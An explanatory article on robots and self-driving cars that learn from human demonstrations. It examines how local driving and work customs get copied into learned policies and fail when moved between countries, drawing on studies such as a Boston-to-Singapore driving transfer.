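# Robots that learn from human demonstrations: cultural habits and the risk of moving them between countries

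## What does it mean for a robot to learn from people, and where does culture come in?

In imitation learning, a robot or self-driving car learns a skill from recordings of people instead of from rules an engineer writes. Researchers use it for driving, factory work, household chores and farming. People in different places drive, pick fruit and pack boxes differently, so a machine that copies them also learns local habits. If a company records people in one country (the source country) and uses the robot in another (the target country), the same behaviour may fail or do harm.

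### The basic terms

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task. The person might be filmed, or might drive a vehicle or steer a robot. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats a demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each made up of the situation at one moment and the action the person took in it. For example, when a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb, the recording might include, ten times a second, the car's speed, its distance from the crossing, the pedestrian's position, and whether the driver then braked, coasted or kept going. A few seconds of this data make one demonstration.

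A training procedure uses many demonstrations to produce a policy, the learned rule that determines the robot's next action from what it senses. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can give a single action for each state or assign a probability to every possible action.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy π to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Training minimises the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. Suppose the recordings hold 100 near-identical approaches to a crossing, and drivers gave way in 70 of them. If p is the policy's probability of giving way, the sum is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The trained policy therefore gives way as often as the local drivers did.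 The formula does not take into account why 70 drivers stopped or whether the other 30 should have.

A policy can score well on that formula and still drive badly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that a policy's success when it runs on its own depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it meets. If no pedestrian in the recordings stepped out without looking, the policy has no example to go on when one does. Such a gap between training and use is called distribution shift, and moving the policy to another country is an obvious way to cause one.

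Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the goals that people seem to pursue, then trains a policy to act on those goals. From the 100 approaches, it might infer that drivers value saving time but value keeping clear of pedestrians more. In principle, this transfers to new places better than cloning, because a goal can still apply on a road where the old braking distances do not. But several goals can fit the same behaviour. A driver who slows at the crossing may care about the pedestrian or about the speed camera behind the tree. Recordings from that street alone are not enough to distinguish these goals, which would lead to different driving in a town without cameras.

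In self-play, copies of one policy learn without a human teacher by interacting in a simulator and receiving rewards, which are numbers that score the outcome. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They point out that a policy can earn such a reward by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. At the crossing, the driving copy and the walking copy could settle on walkers always waiting for a gap, which works between copies but works badly with a person who expects cars to stop.

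To remedy this, they trained a small behaviour-cloning policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised the self-play policy for straying from it. In tests against replayed human traffic, the rate of collisions the policy caused fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. An imitation-only system did worse even with far more data: its rate was 12.5% after training on the same half hour and 1.6% after training on 52 days of driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained without any human data on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where their developers hope to use them. In benchmark tests, these policies disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Training without human data avoids copying people's habits, but it doesn't teach a policy the local laws or customs.

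Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in a new place without training it on data from there. Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further on a smaller set of new data, such as a few weeks of recordings of local drivers approaching crossings. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, describe fine-tuning on new local recordings as the current practice for self-driving cars, and as slow and expensive.

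### Why copy people at all?

People cannot put into words much of what they do well. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The 2024 survey *Leveraging imitation learning in agricultural robotics* makes the same point about farm and food work, such as harvesting peppers or rehanging chickens on a processing line. These tasks require fine motor skill and judgment, and they are hard to describe concisely or standardise because no two fruits or birds are alike.

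The alternative to demonstrations is to write a reward and let the robot learn by trial and error. Rewards are laborious to write. Cornelisse and colleagues cite Gigaflow, an earlier self-play driving system that needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously. Trial and error is also unacceptable at a real crossing with a pedestrian. Demonstrations avoid both problems, but the designer no longer decides, item by item, what goes into the robot's behaviour.

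### Three ways of recording a demonstration

Vehicles with sensors record driving logs in ordinary traffic. Each clip in the Waymo dataset that Cornelisse and colleagues used lasts nine seconds and contains the road layout and the movements of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Such logs record the timing of real driving, where the driver began to brake and how much room she left, but leave out anything that doesn't show up in the recorded movements, such as a nod from the driver or her reason for stopping.

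When researchers replay a log to test a new policy, the other road users also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately because some replayed vehicles run into the test car from behind. At the crossing, a pedestrian who walked because the original driver stopped will walk in the replay even if the new policy does not stop, so researchers can learn little from such a test about how people negotiate with each other.

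For manual tasks, a person can steer the robot itself, either by pushing its arm through the motion or by remote control. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training data, ranks these recordings as closest to what a robot needs because they link what the robot sensed, what it did and what happened next. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) stresses that the robot can perform every recorded motion, because it has already done so, which is not guaranteed when people demonstrate without a robot. These recordings are expensive because every hour requires a robot, an operator and someone to put the objects back. *Ark* (2025), which presents a software framework for robot learning, adds that remote operators have a poor view and struggle to map a gamepad or headset onto the robot's joints, so the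 work often requires skilled people. Remote control can also keep cultural habits out of the data. A fruit picker who tests ripeness with a fingertip cannot do so through a gamepad, so the recording captures an operator's workaround instead of the picker's habit.

Video of people at work is far cheaper to gather than data from physical robots. Most current interest is in egocentric video, which is recorded by a camera worn by the person doing the task. Among the datasets Ye and colleagues list, the largest from physical robots with a stated duration has 3,591 hours, while the largest collection of human video has 967,000 hours. In *Learning by Watching*, Eze and Crick (2024) explain that researchers are also turning to video because robot datasets usually come from controlled settings and represent real surroundings poorly.

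Film can record skills that nobody thought to describe. The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’* follows Ashish Narayan, a technician at a textile factory in Nagpur, whose forehead camera recorded how he eased his grip while freeing a jammed machine so as not to damage the thread. But a camera shows the fingers loosening without measuring their pressure, and hands often hide the point of contact. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* explains that human reviewers then label the footage frame by frame, marking grasp points and splitting the work into steps such as "pick screw" and "align panel". Software must also convert the human hand's motion into one that a robot's hand can make. In a halfway method, people work with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera. This records the gripper's exact path and its opening and closing,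 but not the positions of the robot's joints.

Because of costs, robots tend to be trained on footage from one country and used in another. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that India has become a key place to record such footage because of its large population, relatively low wages and relative openness to new technology. One worker NPR met, Shoba Kirubakaran, packs aprons in the southern city of Karur for $90 a month. Experts told NPR that robots are unlikely to work at scale in India in the near future, because buying and running them costs more than hiring people. If they are right, many of the robots trained on footage of Indian workers will be used in other countries.

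### Five ways in which countries differ

People who ask whether a robot will "fit the culture" of a new country often have several things in mind. It helps to separate five of them: written law, physical conditions, custom, the economics of the work, and individual style. Custom here means an informal way of acting that is common in a place and not determined by law or physical conditions. The examples below are illustrations and do not describe any particular country.

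| Source of difference | At the crossing | On the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Written law | Drivers must stop for anyone waiting at the kerb, or only for someone already on the crossing | Sprayers must keep a set distance from streams, or need not |
| Physical conditions | A narrow street with parked cars hides the pedestrian; a wide one does not | Trees grow flat along wires, or free-standing with fruit deep inside |
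| Custom | A flash of the headlights means "go ahead", or "I am not stopping" | Pickers strip each tree, or leave a few fruits for the birds |
| Economics of the work | Minibus drivers earn by the trip and edge through; salaried drivers wait | Pickers earn by the kilo and pull fast; hourly pickers handle each fruit gently |
| Individual style | One driver brakes early and softly, another late and hard | One picker twists the fruit off, the next snaps the stalk |

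Culture is distinct from law and physical conditions. A car that keeps to the right in a country that drives on the left has broken a written rule, and a gripper too small for the local variety of apple has a hardware problem. Much of the introduction to *Leveraging imitation learning in agricultural robotics* covers physical variation in the size, look and texture of produce and in soil and terrain. Yet studies often treat everything that changes at a border as one difference. Wang and colleagues say that cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules and "interaction patterns". They define interaction patterns as behaviour that road layout, junction design and traffic density bring about, which leaves hardly any room for custom.

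The crossing example involves both law and custom. Two countries can have identical statutes on giving way, while drivers obey the statute in one and ignore it in the other. A behaviour-cloning policy learns only how often drivers obey the law, which is at least partly a matter of custom.

Pay can easily be mistaken for custom because both produce behaviour that a whole workforce shares. We can tell them apart by asking what would change the behaviour. If the minibus drivers began to wait at crossings once they were paid a salary, their hurry came from the fare system, and a robot that collects no fares need not copy it. Individual style can also be mistaken for custom. Ye and colleagues note that demonstrations of the same nominal task vary in path, speed and order of contacts. If all the film of fruit picking from one country shows the same four people, their personal quirks will look like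 a national way of picking, and only filming more pickers can correct that impression.

The remedies differ as well. A developer can write a legal rule into the system, survey the roads or change the gripper without knowing how local people behave, but adapting to custom requires that knowledge. When a policy fails abroad, in testing or in deployment, developers should therefore determine which of the five causes was responsible.

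Studies rarely show whether a robot failed in a new country because of local customs or because of different roads and rules, though some results allow a partial answer. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on driving in Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where vehicles keep to the left. Without further training, it reached its goal in 42% of cases. They then trained it through self-play on Singapore's maps, with local speed limits and traffic densities but no recordings of Singaporean drivers, and the figure rose above 90%. The extra training included no examples of Singaporean custom, so most of the earlier failures must have come from differences in roads and rules. But success meant reaching the destination, so a car could pass the test even if it didn't stop for a pedestrian whom any local driver would have let cross.

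## How does a local habit get into a robot's behaviour, and why can it be dangerous abroad?

A policy trained on Boston traffic copies both the skills and the habits of Boston drivers, because standard training cannot distinguish between them. Methods more complex than behaviour cloning reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Whether a copied habit does harm abroad depends largely on what people there expect.

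### What the cloning formula leaves out

Behaviour cloning searches the policies a model can represent for the one that departs least from the demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the objective in this form:

π̂ = arg min over π of E[ℓ(s, π)], where s follows d(π*)

Here π* stands for the demonstrators, d(π*) for the distribution of situations they encountered, and ℓ(s, π) for the penalty when the policy π departs from what they did in situation s. The penalty can be a count of mismatches, a squared difference or a log loss such as −log π(a | o).

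Suppose the recorded action has three parts: steering, braking and headlights. With a squared penalty,

ℓ = (steering error)² + (braking error)² + (headlight error)²

A driver brakes for a pedestrian and flashes the headlights, as people in that town do. The braking prevents an accident and the flash is a courtesy, but the training formula counts errors in copying either action the same way. A developer could give braking more weight, or leave the headlights out of the recorded controls, and the flashing habit would disappear. Most driving habits, such as how much room people leave and how late they pull out, can't be removed this way because they involve the steering and pedals, which a car needs in order to drive.

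Changing the penalty doesn't help either. Suppose the recordings from two towns are identical. Drivers in the first town hold their speed at a crossing because the police have asked them to keep the road to the hospital clear, while drivers in the second do it because everybody does. The formula gets the same numbers from both towns, so it produces the same policy. A term that separated purpose from habit would have to differ between the towns, but neither ℓ nor d(π*) can, because they depend only on situations and actions.

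*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a theoretical paper, makes the same limit explicit. It defines the data as recordings without rewards and does not assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. The aim is a policy that does about as well as the people it copies, however well or badly that is.

Distribution shift enters through the other half of the formula, d(π*). If nobody in the source country ever drove up to an unmarked junction where five roads meet, training doesn't penalise a policy for behaving absurdly there.

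### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning ought to do better, since it is meant to infer what drivers want. The main obstacle is that the same observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced this approach to learning, calls this degeneracy. One such reward function gives zero reward for everything, which makes every way of driving equally good.

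An invented example shows how a custom can be mistaken for a goal. Drivers in the source country hold their speed past people waiting at the kerb. A driver who stops loses 5 seconds. If the driver carries on, the pedestrian steps out anyway with probability p, and somebody has to brake hard or jump back, which is as bad for the driver as losing C seconds. A driver who minimises expected loss carries on whenever p × C is below 5. At home p is 1%, so any C from 0 up to 500 explains the recordings, and more recordings of this crossing would not narrow that range. In a country where p is 20%, a driver would carry on only if C is below 25. A driver with C = 400 would therefore begin stopping for people soon after arriving there, while one with C = 10 would not.

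Ng and Russell suggested breaking such ties by choosing the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Here that makes matters worse, because carrying on beats stopping by 5 − 0.01C seconds. The difference is largest at C = 0, so their method would choose the reward of a driver who doesn't mind conflicts at all. Recordings of other situations, such as drivers swerving to avoid a child, would rule out C = 0, but not necessarily a reward that includes a bonus for never stopping at crossings. A robot with that reward would pursue the custom for its own sake.

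Any method that infers people's goals from their actions needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most algorithms assume people choose close to the best action for their goals, with some random error. A driver who holds her speed only because everyone around her does, without considering the alternatives, breaks that assumption, and the algorithm will treat her habit as a preference. Skalse and Abate also cite evidence that people treat risk and delay differently from the way the standard models assume. An algorithm can't simply learn the assumption and the goals together from one stream of data. Skalse and Abate report a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this approach always allows unsatisfactory solutions if the algorithm favours the simplest joint explanation.

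*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines whether a learned reward that yields the right behaviour in one environment will still do so when the environment changes. This is trivial to guarantee if only the starting situation changes, but impossible to guarantee if the rule that determines what follows each action can change arbitrarily. For a car, that rule includes how other people react. A reward learned in one district of a city may therefore work in the next, but it is not guaranteed to work in a country where pedestrians respond differently to an approaching car.

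Demonstrations from several countries could narrow the choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, under a particular model of slightly random behaviour, recordings from sufficiently different environments can help identify the reward. In the crossing example, recordings from the country where p is 20% would show whether C is above or below 25. However, the proof requires demonstrators in both places to share the same reward, and drivers in two countries may well differ in their values as well as their road conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows a practical weakness. It constructs an example in which two sets of demonstrations should be enough to identify the reward, but the demonstrators are only approximately optimal under the learned reward, which then performs very poorly in a third environment.

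### Cues that hold only at home

A policy can also brake at the right moments at home while responding to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of the same driving network. The first receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the first brakes only when the light is already on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian, while the second responds to the pedestrian and drives well.

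De Haan and colleagues divide what a policy observes into causes, which influenced the demonstrator's action, and nuisance variables, which merely accompany it. A policy trained by cloning can rely on either, because both predict the action. Testing it on held-out recordings won't reveal the mistake, since the nuisance variables accompany the action there too. They confirmed this with simple control tasks and video games, in which they added the player's previous action to what the policy could see. In Pong, the extra information improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in actual play.

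Driving shows the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record predicted human driving better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the policy without it, although the spread around both averages was wide. Recent movement is a strong cue to a driver's next action because drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for cases where the policy repeats the previous action instead of responding to the road.

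In these experiments, the link between cue and action broke when the policy took over from the human. Moving the policy to another country can also break that link. Suppose every busy pedestrian crossing in the source country has a flashing amber beacon. Drivers there brake for the people, but a small bright light in a fixed place is easier to detect than a person half hidden by a parked van, and a policy that brakes for beacons will match the recordings almost perfectly. It could pass every test at home and then drive straight through a crossing in a country that doesn't use beacons. Household robots face the same risk from local ways of laying a table. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may work out the cup's position from the bowl, in which case it will succeed only while the bowl is there.

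To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then compared the subsets by trying them out or by asking an expert about situations where they led to different actions. For a robot going abroad, both checks have to include the target country, because a cue that never fails at home will pass every check made at home. *GABRIL* (2025), which still treats causal confusion as a common problem in training, instead uses records of where the demonstrator was looking. These records would help with the beacon if drivers watched the people, but would reinforce the mistake if drivers had learned to look for the beacon.

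### How small mistakes grow

Even a policy with no misleading cues makes occasional errors, and in a task with many steps, each error changes the situations it faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting penalty can grow with the square of the task's length. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator met, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε, where the penalty for each step is at most 1.

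At each step the policy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it into a situation absent from the demonstrations, where it may get every remaining step wrong. Because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and lead to errors on up to T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that recovers from each mistake at once makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and one that never recovers makes about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first figure to 0.2 but raises the second to about 19.

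This process starts earlier in unfamiliar surroundings. The error rate ε applies to situations from the source country, so a developer who measured it at 0.001 there still doesn't know the rate on foreign roads. If it is 0.02, the policy that never recovers gets about 57 of its 100 steps wrong. Other people can make things worse. Suppose a car stops a metre too far forward at a foreign junction because the markings are unfamiliar. Local drivers squeeze past in front of it, which no driver did in the recordings, and the policy must make its next decision in a scene even further from its training.

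How bad the growth is in practice remains disputed. T²ε is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues show that the total error grows only in proportion to T if the policy rarely errs in the situations it actually reaches and a competent driver could recover from any one mistake within a few steps. Foster and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed also grows only in proportion to the task's length if training uses the log loss and one model for all time steps, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Drivers in a town where people give way 70 times in 100 don't behave that consistently. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable in general, although it can shrink to linear growth when mistakes are recoverable.

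The problem may be worse for robots, because steering angles and joint positions vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some such systems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task if the policy is smooth and deterministic, even when the system itself tends to settle after a disturbance. In a simulation they built to be hard, ordinary cloning accumulated so much error that random control inputs eventually did better. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by refining random noise, did better than cloning, and it improved further when it ran several actions in a row without checking the surroundings again (action chunking). But a policy that runs eight actions in a row at ten per second can't respond for up to 0.8 seconds when somebody steps out at a crossing.

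Better data also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over possible situations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies exploratory recording as a remedy alongside chunking. The best-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced. The robot runs its current policy, an expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developer retrains the policy with these answers added to the data. After several rounds, the data covers the policy's own mistakes. If the robot is a car to be used abroad, an expert from the source country can teach it to get back into its lane, but their answers about when to give way will follow the habits of their own country.

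### Customs as coordination

Other people's behaviour, rather than any of these mechanisms, explains why a habit that worked well at home can become dangerous abroad when the robot reproduces it faithfully. Many customs solve what game theorists call a coordination problem, in which each person does best by matching what the others do, and more than one way of matching would work. The standard example is two drivers who meet on a road. The numbers below are invented scores for the first and second driver.

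| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| First driver keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers keep left, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both keep right, so game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium. Neither side is inherently safer. If a share q of oncoming drivers keeps left, keeping left earns q − 10(1 − q) on average and keeping right earns (1 − q) − 10q, so left is the better choice exactly when q is above one half. A policy copied from people who keep left learns to keep left too, which puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic in countries where people keep right.

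The law sets which side of the road to drive on, and a developer can look it up. Informal customs often work the same way but are unwritten. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the "Pittsburgh left", in which oncoming cars let a driver waiting to turn left go first when the light turns green. A policy trained elsewhere and used in Pittsburgh would set off on green and repeatedly have to brake hard for cars turning across its path. A policy trained in Pittsburgh and moved to another city could do worse, by turning in front of oncoming drivers who don't expect to wait.

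A pedestrian crossing can also work in two ways. Either drivers hold their speed and pedestrians wait for a gap, or drivers stop and pedestrians cross. In an invented example, a car that has learned to hold its speed is moved to a country where drivers stop. It passes waiting pedestrians 50 times a day. At home, where people expect this, 1% step out anyway, which makes 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 conflicts a day. Abroad, 20% step out because cars there normally stop, which makes 50 × 0.20 = 10. Conflicts are twenty times as frequent even though the car's policy hasn't changed, and the car would score as well as before on recordings from home.

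The calculation assumes that pedestrians treat the robot like any other car. They might learn to recognise it and hang back, and good emergency brakes would prevent injury in many of the conflicts. But a more cautious policy isn't automatically safer. A car that stops for every pedestrian in a country where drivers never do may be hit from behind. On a road with two lanes in each direction, it may also lead a pedestrian to walk out in front of a driver in the next lane who doesn't intend to stop.

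Habits differ in how much they depend on other people. If a robot leaves a few fruits on each tree because its teachers did, the grower loses some fruit but nobody gets hurt. The distance a robot keeps from people, which it may have learned from its operators, is an intermediate case, because people differ in what distance they find intrusive. Before moving a robot abroad, developers should first check the habits that other people rely on to predict what it will do.

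### What happens when developers pool countries

One possible fix is to train a single policy on demonstrations from both countries, but the wrong training objective can produce a behaviour used in neither.

Take a straight road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, so that the middle of each lane lies 1.75 metres from the centre line. Count positions to the right as positive. Half the data comes from a country where people drive at +1.75 and half from one where they drive at −1.75. The policy receives no signal about its location, and nothing in the camera image gives it away. A squared-error objective then chooses the position c that minimises

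½(c − 1.75)² + ½(c + 1.75)² = c² + 1.75²

The minimum is at c = 0, so the policy drives along the centre line. If 90% of the data comes from the country that drives on the right, the minimum is the weighted average, 0.9 × 1.75 − 0.1 × 1.75 = 1.4 metres to the right. The car then drives 35 centimetres too close to oncoming traffic in that country, which a test engineer might mistake for imprecise lane-keeping, and on the wrong side of the road in the other country.

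*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) states the general point that a model trained on squared error, or one that outputs a single bell curve, returns the average of the demonstrated actions, which is usually an action nobody took. Zhu and colleagues note that many driving systems train on absolute error instead. The median minimises that error, so with the 90/10 mix the policy drives at exactly +1.75 metres, which is the centre of the majority's lane but the wrong side of the road for everyone else. With equal shares, every position between the two lane centres gives the same error, so the objective doesn't determine where the car goes.

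Several model designs avoid averaging because they can represent two separate answers. Mixture-density models output several bell curves with a weight for each. Behavior Transformers, which the survey *Physical AI* describes, sort the recorded actions into groups, predict a group and then add a fine correction. Energy-based models score candidate actions and search for one with a good score. Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an action step by step, so different noise can lead to either lane. Action chunking alone doesn't prevent averaging, since a model can average whole sequences as well as single actions.

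These designs can also fail. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) warns that dividing actions into categories can separate things that belong together. A policy trained on pooled data might then combine one country's speed with another's following distance. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* finds that some diffusion and flow policies are also prone to losing some of the demonstrated alternatives, especially if small changes in the noise can make only small changes in the action. *Physical AI* notes that a policy able to represent two strategies may still switch between them mid-task.

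These models have a more basic problem with customs, because researchers developed them for tasks in which any of the demonstrated actions will do, such as passing an obstacle on either side. A model that reproduces the equal mix of lanes will choose the left lane half the time in both countries. It avoids the centre line, but to choose the correct lane it also needs information about which country it is in.

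Zhu and colleagues therefore call training across regions without a location signal an ill-posed problem. Their model, AnyD, receives a region code along with the camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The code changes how strongly the network weighs different features of the image, so the model can use what regions have in common and still adapt to their differences. On three public datasets from 11 locations, AnyD beat comparable systems without this mechanism by over 14% when predicting recorded driving. A region code lets a developer pool data from several countries safely, but it doesn't help in a country where nobody has recorded data, because it covers only regions in the training data.

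A policy may also ignore the signal if something else in the data gives the same information. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a robot arm's policy on two sets of demonstrations. One paired camera position A with instruction C, and the other paired position B with instruction D. When given instruction D with the camera in position A, the robot carried out C, because it had learned to act on the camera position and ignore the instruction. Pooled driving data could cause the same problem if every car in one country had its camera on the roof and every car in the other had it behind the windscreen. A car in the second country with a roof camera might then follow the first country's customs, whatever its region code.

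Xing and colleagues also calculate the strength of such a shortcut, measured as the link between an irrelevant feature (the camera) and a relevant one (the instruction) on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large sets with nothing in common, the link is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variety within the two sets in bits, added up over both features. With one camera position and one instruction in each set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position fully predicts the instruction. When C is 12 bits, the link falls to 0.25. Overlap between the sets also weakens the link. A developer who pools data from several countries should therefore use the same range of vehicles and camera positions in each, so that the equipment does not indicate the country.

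## What happens when a driving system meets foreign roads and traffic rules?

A driving policy cloned from one city's drivers performs worse in a foreign city, though the headline figures overstate the loss. Researchers can trace more of it to the roads than to the people using them.

The most detailed test is Wang and colleagues' simulated move between Boston and Singapore. They used recordings of real traffic from nuPlan, a public dataset, with 3,200 nine-second clips per city for training and 800 for testing. Each test starts with the vehicles in their positions at the start of a clip, and a vehicle succeeds if it comes within two metres of its destination in less than nine seconds. The Boston policy had a 42% success rate in Singapore, compared with 55% for a policy cloned from Singaporean drivers. The Boston policy's success rate rose to between 87% and 94% after self-play on Singapore's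 map, a method that Wang and colleagues call NOMAD.

### Learning a city from its map

The policy receives the car's speed and destination, the positions of nearby vehicles, and the lanes and road edges within 100 metres. It doesn't use camera images. Ten times a second, it outputs a small change in position and heading. Wang and colleagues first train it by behaviour cloning on the Boston clips.

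They then build a simulator from the lane-level map of Singapore. A program places cars in the lanes at a density typical of the city, gives them speeds close to the local limit, and picks each car a destination up to 200 metres further along the road. Eight such scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of map make 25,600 training scenes. A scene specifies where each car starts and where it should go, but not how anyone drove in between. The maps had no posted speed limits, so Wang and colleagues used the highest starting speed in recorded traffic on each piece of map. They also estimated traffic density from the recordings. A developer could get both figures from other sources.

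Every car in these scenes runs a copy of the Boston policy, and the copies go on learning through self-play. A car gains 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for straying from what it learned in Boston, the same remedy for strange driving that Cornelisse and colleagues used. The adapted policy π maximises

reward term − λ × average of D(π⁰, π), with λ = 0.08

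Here π⁰ is the original Boston policy. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in a situation o, summed over all actions a:

D(π⁰, π) = Σ π⁰(a | o) log [π⁰(a | o) / π(a | o)]

Suppose the Boston policy gives way at a junction with probability 0.7. If the adapted policy gives way there with probability 0.5, D is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.08. If the probability drops to 0.1, D rises to 1.03. The adapted policy can therefore depart slightly from Boston behaviour with little penalty, but a large departure is worthwhile only if it earns enough extra reward.

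Training penalizes the policy 0.75 for leaving the road, which gives it a strong incentive to learn Singapore's lanes. Training doesn't penalize it for giving way later than Singaporean drivers do unless this causes a collision, and the other cars in the simulator are copies of the same policy, with the same timing. NOMAD should therefore tend to produce a car that can drive on Singapore's streets but keeps Boston's driving customs.

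Training took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. The success rate is a range because Wang and colleagues saved versions of the policy at different stages of training. They also tried self-play on Boston's roads instead of Singapore's. The resulting policy did better in Singapore than the purely cloned one but much worse than NOMAD, so the target city's map is essential.

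### How much of the failure comes from the move?

The Boston policy succeeded in 42% of cases in Singapore, while a policy cloned from Singaporean drivers succeeded in 55%. The move therefore accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the Boston policy's failures. This means the rise from 42% to around 90% doesn't measure how much the two cities differ. The penalty was larger in the opposite direction. In Boston, the Singapore policy succeeded in 37% of cases and the local policy in 56%, a gap of 19 points.

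The remaining failures reflect weak training. The 3,200 clips from each city amount to eight hours of traffic, and Wang and colleagues note that imitation needs far more data to become robust. Self-play gave the policy much more practice and also put that practice on the right streets, and the difference between 42% and 90% reflects both changes. Many of the failures that self-play fixed therefore had nothing to do with moving abroad.

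Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures by what went wrong:

| Outcome | Boston policy in Singapore | Same, after NOMAD | Singapore policy in Boston | Same, after NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 33.3% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Collided | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

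In Singapore, the Boston policy left the road in 36.0% of all attempts, which is more than three fifths of its failures and suggests a problem with road layout. In one example, two cars drift off a narrow Singaporean road within 2.4 seconds because the policy learned to steer in wider lanes. In Boston, however, more than half of the Singapore policy's failures were cars that ran out of time. Lane width would explain part of this difference, since a policy trained in narrow lanes has extra room in wide ones. The timeouts are harder to interpret because the car may have been too cautious, too slow for the local traffic or stuck behind something, and some of those causes could involve local habits of speed.

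The breakdown also lacks a baseline, because it covers policies away from home but not the cloned Boston policy in Boston. There, it failed in 44% of cases and may often have left the road too. Layout is the best-supported explanation for the failures after the move to Singapore, but the table can't show how many of the road departures the move caused.

### Keeping to the wrong side

Some failures clearly came from the national habit of keeping to one side of the road. In one Singapore test, two approaching cars started in their proper left-hand lanes, but both drifted right, as Boston drivers would, and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. In a Boston test, a car running the Singapore policy drifted left into another car's path after 3.6 seconds. By the end of that clip, three of the four cars the policy controlled had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its destination.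 After NOMAD training, all four kept right and reached their destinations.

To test how much the driving side mattered, Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, then ran the Boston policy on it again. Its success rate rose from 42.3% to 44.0%. On a mirrored Boston map, the Singapore policy's success rate rose from 36.7% to 38.2%. Correcting only the driving side would therefore have recovered less than 2 points of a loss of 13 or 19 points. NOMAD also brought a similar gain between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities.

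This result probably understates the danger on a real road. Every moving vehicle in these tests ran the same policy, so two Boston-trained cars that had both crossed to the right could pass each other safely. A Singaporean driver would stay on the left and meet the robot car in her own lane. The test scenes were also sparse, with a median of three vehicles, so many cars never met oncoming traffic.

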